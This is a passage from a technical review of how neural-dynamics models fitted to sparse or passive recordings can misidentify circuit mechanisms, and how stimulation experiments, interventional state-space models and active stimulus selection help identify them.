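In most brain areas, experimenters record a small fraction of the cells. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, tested what this does to a fitted model. They built two circuits that add up an input over time, as the circuit that holds the eyes in position does. One was a line attractor, in which feedback sustains the total. The other was a feedforward chain, in which each unit passes its activity to the next and nothing returns:

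$$\tau \frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + x_{k-1}$$

A chain of units can hold a memory even though no single unit can. If a pulse sets the first of 100 units to 1, the summed activity stays above 0.99 for about 78 time constants while the pulse moves down the chain, then falls as the pulse leaves the end.

Qian and colleagues recorded 5% of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear dynamical system, a model in which each variable's next value is a weighted sum of all the variables' present values. Both fitted models were line attractors. They traced the error to the fitting procedure, which accounts for the influence of unrecorded neurons by giving the recorded ones connections to themselves.

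Two units show how this happens. Let a hidden unit $h$ receive random input and drive a recorded unit $y$, with no feedback anywhere:

$$\tau \frac{dh}{dt} = -h + \text{noise}, \qquad \tau \frac{dy}{dt} = -y + h$$

The activity of $y$ is smoother than its own time constant would make it, because $h$ has already smoothed the noise. The correlation between values of $y$ a time $s$ apart is $(1 + s/\tau)\,e^{-s/\tau}$. Suppose a researcher samples $y$ every half time constant and predicts each value from the one before. The correlation between neighbouring samples is 0.91, which a single unit would produce only if its time constant were $5.3\tau$, so the fit gives $y$ a false self-connection of 0.81. Sampling every tenth of a time constant increases the apparent time constant to $21\tau$ and the false self-connection to 0.95, close to the value of 1 at which a unit holds its activity indefinitely.

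Pushing $y$ shows that the first fitted model is wrong. Three time constants after a push, 5% of the displacement remains in the true circuit, whereas the fitted model predicts 57%. The test would be weaker if the light also reached the hidden unit. If it displaced both units equally, 74% of the displacement in $y$ would remain after one time constant, not far from the 83% that the fitted model predicts.

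Qian and colleagues found that the risk of fitting false dynamics depends on whether the connections are normal. In a normal network, the directions in which activity evolves independently are perpendicular, and the fitted model recovered roughly the right time constants. In a non-normal network, such as the chain, those directions are skewed, activity in one can feed another, and the fit may contain slow dynamics that the circuit lacks. Fitted models acquired false line attractors, fixed points and limit cycles (loops that the activity repeats). Cortical circuits are probably non-normal, because Dale's law alone tends to make them so.

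Recording every unit is no complete protection, since the unrestricted programs of Lueckmann and colleagues relied on false connections even with complete recordings.

An experimenter can tell a chain from a line attractor by varying which unit is stimulated. A lasting response to one pulse is not enough, because a pulse that enters near the start of a chain also lasts. In a 100-unit chain, pushing the first unit affects the total for about 100 time constants, while pushing the 95th affects it for only about six. In a line attractor, pushing any unit that contributes to the memory has a lasting effect, and the pattern of activity across units stays the same instead of moving from cell to cell.

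Sparse recording does not always mislead. In *CORNN* (2023), a group that included Dinc fitted a network to 10% of the units in a simulated circuit, and the network still predicted the response to a new perturbation. The later framework of Dinc and colleagues suggests one reason. They calculated how well a sample of units can reconstruct a latent variable when the researcher already knows the units' encoding and embedding weights. Even then, a reconstruction from a very small sample can be far off. But the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of units in it, so it depends much more on the number of recorded units than on the fraction of the circuit they make up. If the standard deviation of single contributions is twice their mean, 100 units give an error of about 20% and 10,000 units about 2%.

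The percentage of cells recorded isn't enough to judge a fitted attractor, because the kind of circuit also matters. A rank-one network is normal only if its encoding and embedding weights are proportional, and they were nearly proportional in the trained flip-flop networks. Almost any large sample of such a network includes units that both reflect and sustain the memory. In a chain of 100 units, however, a sample of five leaves long stretches of unrecorded units between them.

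### Correct hidden states with the wrong rules

One might hope that a model has found the mechanism once its latent variables match the true hidden ones. Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, tested this on the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley devised for the electrical spikes of the squid's giant axon. The equations contain three hidden variables, called gates, which control the flow of sodium and potassium. Each gate moves towards a value set by the voltage $V$:

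$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{m_\infty(V) - m}{\tau_m(V)}$$

and likewise for the gates $n$ and $h$. Zang and colleagues simulated 2,600 recordings of current and voltage and trained models to predict the next 20 milliseconds from the previous 15. The models had no information about the gates. After fixing each model, the researchers fitted a map from its latent variables and the voltage to the gates, and then asked whether the decoded gates changed over time as the equations require.

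With three latent variables, the map recovered the gates almost perfectly on familiar kinds of stimulation ($R^2$ of 0.995), but the same map reached only 0.38 on new kinds. For models with six latent variables, the $R^2$ on new kinds was 0.84. In a voltage clamp, where the experimenter sets the voltage and measures the current, the map decoded gate $m$ with an $R^2$ above 0.99. Yet the rate of change that the model implied for $m$ agreed poorly with the true rate on the same samples.

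Part of the explanation is that the voltage alone predicted $m$ with an $R^2$ of 0.976. Gate $m$ is fast and follows the voltage closely, so most of the score came from a quantity that the experimenter had chosen. The rest follows from an exact identity. If $\hat m$ is the decoded gate and $f$ is the true rule,

$$\widehat{\frac{dm}{dt}} - f(m, V) = \left[\widehat{\frac{dm}{dt}} - f(\hat m, V)\right] - \frac{\hat m - m}{\tau_m(V)}$$

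The last term divides the decoding error by the gate's time constant. An error of 0.01 contributes 0.1 per millisecond for a gate with a time constant of 0.1 milliseconds, but 0.002 per millisecond for one with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. The bracketed term can cancel this contribution or add to it, so the same decoding score can occur with very different errors in the dynamics.

Zang and colleagues ran the same procedure on variables known to be correct, and the rates for $m$ agreed well, so the test itself probably did not cause the failure. The finding applies to the models and maps they tried, and another map might do better. But even when a decoder recovers a hidden variable, the model may still fail to predict the effects of changing that variable.

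### Cutting a variable off from its past

A state-space model describes recordings with a few latent variables $x_t$, a rule $g$ for how they evolve, and a map $f$ from them to the recorded activity $y_t$. Nejatbakhsh and Wang (2025), in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Interventional State Space Models*, proposed a version for experiments with stimulation, and Tolle and colleagues extended it to nonlinear dynamics:

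$$x_{t+1} = m_t \odot g(x_t) + B u_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad y_t \sim P\big(y_t \mid f(x_t)\big)$$

The table $B$ specifies which latent variables each stimulation channel drives, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. The mask $m_t$ has a zero for each latent variable being driven at that moment and a one for each of the others, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The next value of a driven variable therefore depends on the input and the noise but not on the previous state. An intervention that cuts a variable off from its usual causes like this is called hard. An ordinary state-space model has no mask and adds the input to the value the variable would otherwise have had.

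Cutting the link to the past removes an ambiguity that passive data leave open. Suppose two latent variables decay separately, keeping 90% and 50% of their values at each step, with equally strong noise in every direction. A researcher could describe the same activity with the mixtures $(x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The two descriptions have the tables

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

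The first mechanism has two memories that do not affect each other, while the second has two variables that excite each other. Both fit every passive recording equally well.

Now let the experimenter fix $x_1$ from outside. In the first description, one variable loses its past and the other carries on. In the second, both mixtures lose the part of their past that came from $x_1$ and keep the part that came from $x_2$, and no mask of zeros and ones can express that. More generally, let the table $M$ convert the true variables into those of a rival model, and let $m_j$ and $\hat m_i$ be the mask entries for true variable $j$ and rival variable $i$. Tolle and colleagues show that both models can fit the stimulated data only if

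$$(m_j - \hat m_i)\, M_{ij} = 0$$

for every intervention. If some intervention masks one of the two variables and not the other, $M_{ij}$ has to be zero, so the rival variable cannot contain any of the true one. With enough different interventions, each rival variable is a copy of a single true variable.

Under the theorem, two models of this class that imply exactly the same distribution of recordings, with and without stimulation, have the same latent variables up to order, scale and zero point. They therefore also have the same rule $g$, after adjusting for those differences. Nejatbakhsh and Wang had proved this for linear dynamics and piecewise-linear observation maps.

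Tolle and colleagues distinguish two ways a fitted model can be wrong. Identification error arises when several models in the chosen class fit the data equally well, and interventions reduce it. Mismatch arises when the class does not contain the true system, and only a more flexible class reduces it. For example, a linear model cannot represent two separate wells, however much the system is stimulated, and a flexible model fitted to passive data may still miss the transitions between them.

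### What the guarantee requires

The interventions have to be hard, meaning that the result must not depend on the variable's previous state, though they need not set the variable to an exact value. Electrical stimulation and most optogenetic activation add current to whatever a cell is already receiving, so they may not qualify. A very strong input comes closer, much as a strong pulse saturates a tanh unit and makes its other inputs irrelevant. Tolle and colleagues suggest that optogenetic silencing may be hard enough.

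In a simulated system with two wells, the correlation between recovered and true latent variables was 0.98 with fully hard interventions. It fell gradually as the interventions softened, and recovery was poor when the stimulation was purely additive. A more general model that could represent any degree of hardness never recovered the variables nearly as well, because allowing every possible effect of the input removes the constraint that distinguishes the rival descriptions.

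A second difficulty is that the mask applies to latent variables, but experimenters stimulate cells. Overwriting one unit of a low-rank network changes a latent variable only a little, so the variable still carries most of the information from its past. To set the latent variable directly, the experimenter would have to control most of the units that contribute to it.

The observation map must be injective, meaning that two different latent states never produce the same noise-free activity. This assumption fails in the two-unit example above if only $y$ is recorded, because many values of $h$ are compatible with any given $y$. The theorem therefore assumes recordings in which every relevant latent variable has a distinguishable effect, and it does not solve the problem that Qian and colleagues raised. It also requires that measurement noise not erase information, which holds in common models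 of spike counts and voltages.

The proof assumes that the Gaussian noise in the dynamics has the same size and shape in every state. A rival model that bent or unevenly stretched the latent space would make the noise vary between states, so only affine changes of coordinates remain possible. The interventions then reduce these to reordering, rescaling and shifting. The noise argument no longer applies if the real noise grows with activity, as the variability of neurons often does. The proof also needs at least one state in which every small change in the latent variables affects the next state.

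Full support means that the latent variables can take any combination of values in every condition, including without stimulation. Gaussian noise meets this requirement in theory because it gives every state some probability. In the system with two wells, however, crossing from one well to the other was so unlikely that a recording would never contain it. The theorem applies to unlimited data, and Tolle and colleagues accept that in practice the training data identify the dynamics only in the states they cover.

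Finally, for every pair of latent variables, some intervention has to drive exactly one of the two. Four channels can separate 12 variables, because each channel either drives a variable or doesn't, which gives 16 possible combinations. But 50 channels that all drive the same variables separate none of them. Researchers have the most control over this assumption because they can choose the channels.

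### Three decision models and two brains

Tolle and colleagues first applied the method to three models of decision-making whose undisturbed activity can look the same: a single resting state driven by its input, a line attractor, and a pair of wells. For each model, they simulated 40 trials of 20 seconds, with about 15 brief pulses of varied strength per trial, and recorded ten noise-free measurements of two latent variables.

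A linear interventional model recovered the single resting state and the line attractor but merged the two wells into one. A nonlinear model recovered all three. The conditions were favourable because the simulated pulses were exactly as hard as the model assumes. The flow patterns compared also came from the training run that best matched the true dynamics, and an experimenter could not select a run that way.

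For real recordings the truth is unknown, so the researchers used two other scores, both correlations between the model's output and the recorded activity. For reconstruction, the model receives the whole recording and reproduces it. For a rollout, it receives only the activity before stimulation and predicts the rest from its own dynamics and the known input.

Nejatbakhsh and Wang had already reported that their original model outperformed ordinary state-space models on recordings from mouse frontal cortex during light stimulation and from macaque prefrontal cortex during electrical stimulation. Tolle and colleagues used 685 stimulated and 686 control trials from one macaque, with 96 electrodes and 12 stimulation sites. The nonlinear model reconstructed both kinds of trial better than the linear one, and its advantage in rollouts was largest on stimulated trials. This is evidence about predicting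 responses to new pulses at sites already seen in training, because the test trials included no new sites.

In recordings from a patient with epilepsy, they left out one of 50 stimulation sites altogether. To predict its effect, they trained a small network to convert a site's position in the brain into its column of $B$. On ten trials at the omitted site, the nonlinear model's rollouts correlated with the recorded responses at 0.71 (about 50% of the variance), compared with 0.37 (about 14%) for the linear model.

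The omitted site was 3.5 millimetres from the nearest site used in training. A demanding comparison would be to use the average response recorded at that neighbour as the prediction. Tolle and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and point out that their theorem covers only stimulated sites. They also used the model to simulate stimulation of 77 pairs of contacts, 33 of which nobody had stimulated. In these simulations, pairs in tissue that doctors had linked to the seizures gave larger and longer responses than pairs in healthy tissue. That fits clinical expectations, but Tolle and colleagues describe it as a pilot with one patient.

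The good predictions also do not show that the model found the brain's own latent variables. From each fitted table $B$, the researchers estimated the share of latent-variable pairs that at least one channel separates, which was 93% for the monkey and 44% for the patient. More than half of the pairs in the human model therefore fail a condition of the theorem, and different mixtures of those variables might have predicted the responses just as well.

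### Teaching a model what inputs do

Patients can't undergo hundreds of test pulses, so a practical model has to be trained on other people's data and then adapted to a new person with little data. García Alanis and colleagues call a model perturbationally valid if, after this adaptation, it still predicts how activity will develop from a given state under a given input. They propose testing this with inputs that weren't used in the adaptation.

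Their simulation used the family of two-well systems from the beginning of this section, which varied in gain, well depth and asymmetry. They trained one neural network on 60 systems without input and an identical network on the same number of trajectories with random pulses. For each of 20 new systems, they then froze the shared connections in both networks and adjusted three numbers, using 2 to 100 examples of how fast the activity changed at a given state and input. About half of these examples came from periods with input, so both networks had some information about how the new system responded to input.

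With two to five examples, the network trained on pulses was clearly better at predicting the effect of a new pulse and the pulse strength at which systems begin to cross. The network trained without input sometimes predicted a crossing correctly even though its predicted dynamics hardly changed with the input, so a single correct outcome was weak evidence. Testing a range of pulse strengths revealed the error, because that network's predicted probability of crossing rose too early and too gradually.

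Pulses show how the input acts, which García Alanis and colleagues call excitation, and also carry the system through states it would otherwise rarely visit, which is coverage. To separate these benefits, the researchers trained one network on the states visited during pulses but with the input removed, and another on ordinary states paired with varied inputs. The table gives the errors after adaptation with two examples, averaged over five complete repetitions.

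| Training | Error in dynamics with input | Error in the shape of the wells |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage only | 3.12 | 1.48 |
| Excitation only | 1.61 | 1.22 |

Excitation reduced the error in the dynamics 1.94-fold and did so in all five repetitions. It was better in only two of the five for the shape of the wells, which does not depend on the input. Training with both gave the lowest errors on every measure.

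Some of this advantage comes from the experiment's design, because training only on zero input gives a network no signal for adjusting the connections that carry the input. A few examples could not make up for that, and adjusting all the connections during adaptation helped but did not close the gap. The design also made the task easier, since the systems had one fully visible variable, the researchers supplied exact rates of change instead of estimates from noisy recordings, and the three adjustable numbers matched the three properties that differed between systems.

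The benefit was also confined to small samples. With two or three examples, a cubic equation of the correct form, fitted to each new system alone, found two wells in none of the 20 systems, whereas the network trained on pulses found them in 18. With eight examples, the cubic equation was already competitive with the network. The factor of 1.94 is therefore weak evidence of how much stimulation data would help a model of real brains, where nobody knows the correct form.

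### Choosing what to stimulate

Tolle and colleagues used their simulated two-well system to compare stimulation protocols. Raising the number of pulses in the training data from none to about 600 improved recovery of the latent variables from near chance to nearly perfect. For a fixed number of pulses, varying their strength improved recovery by 1.86 standard deviations, and varying their timing improved it by 0.71. The worst protocol delivered identical pulses at regular intervals, as many experiments do.

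Varying the pulse strength helps because a hard pulse of fixed strength always puts the variable in nearly the same place. The data then show only how the activity evolves from that place and from its resting states, and the model has to extrapolate to other starting points. Pulses of many strengths start the system on both sides of the boundary between the wells and at different distances from it.

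Across these protocols, reconstruction accuracy stayed near its maximum even when the model had failed to recover the latent variables. A model that receives the whole recording can correct its state at every step, so errors in its dynamics barely affect the reconstruction. Rollout accuracy closely tracked how well the model recovered the latent variables. Experimenters can therefore use it to check recovery, since measuring it doesn't require knowing the true latent variables.

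In active learning, an experimenter chooses each stimulus based on earlier responses instead of fixing a protocol in advance. *Benchmarking Geometric Assumptions in Active Learning for Non-Normal Neural Dynamics* (Müller, Hennig and colleagues, 2026) compared such strategies on simulated linear networks of 100 neurons whose activity evolved in three latent dimensions. The table shows how many stimulations each strategy needed to learn the latent dynamics as well as 1,000 random stimulations did. The first two strategies adapt methods from Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) and Ogino and colleagues (2026).

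| Strategy | Normal network | Slightly non-normal | Strongly non-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagenmaker: spread input evenly over the directions with the largest total response | 56 | 93 | 116 |
| Ogino: spread the evoked activity evenly over all directions | 116 | 199 | 313 |
| Hybrid: spread input evenly over the leading directions of the estimated connections | 16 | 24 | 42 |
| Balanced: stimulate each estimated encoding direction equally often | 25 | 25 | 19 |

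In a strongly non-normal network, the encoding directions are nearly parallel, so a strategy restricted to perpendicular inputs often uses patterns that evoke little response. The balanced strategy instead uses the inputs that the network amplifies. But it is worse for learning the whole table of connections, where it needed about 190 stimulations to reach the benchmark while the other three strategies needed 73 to 88.

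These savings are for linear networks in which every neuron is recorded. They matter most for the circuits that Qian and colleagues warn about, but those warnings concern unrecorded neurons. Müller and colleagues also list partial observation as a limitation of their benchmark.

A more modest aim is to find out which cells respond when the experimenter stimulates a given target. Morra, Fouke and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal photostimulation selection for iterative activity maps*, estimate a probability $\hat\theta$ for each pair of target and responder and give the pair an ambiguity score:

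$$A = \left(1 - 2\,\lvert\hat\theta - 0.5\rvert\right)\,\text{Var}(\theta)$$

The variance measures how uncertain the estimate still is. The next target is the one with the highest total variance over all responders. If every probability is equally likely at the outset, then after ten trials the variance is 0.019 for a cell that responded five times and 0.006 for a cell that never responded. Further trials therefore go mostly to targets whose effects are still uncertain.

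In a simulation with 24 targets and 20 responders, where each method could use only a quarter of the trials, this rule came closer than three alternatives to the map built from all of them. In larval zebrafish, a version of the rule combined with compressed sensing came closest to the full map using 5% of the trials. Compressed sensing assumes that most possible connections are absent. Both results come from replaying trials that had already been collected, so the method has not yet chosen targets during a live experiment. The map also does not identify the mechanism. A cell may respond because the target contacts it directly or because activity passed through several other cells, and a response probability does not describe how activity changes afterwards.

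When the rival mechanisms are known, the experimenter can instead look for the stimulus for which their predictions differ most. Zang and colleagues did something similar when they chose additional voltage-clamp protocols. Without using information about the true gates, they ranked candidate protocols by how strongly the predicted response depended on the latent state and by how much two trained models' predictions differed. In the two-well example, a circuit with a gain of 1 crosses to the other well when a sustained input exceeds 0.385, and a circuit with a gain of 0.5 crosses when it exceeds 0.77. A sustained input between those values therefore leaves the two circuits in different wells.
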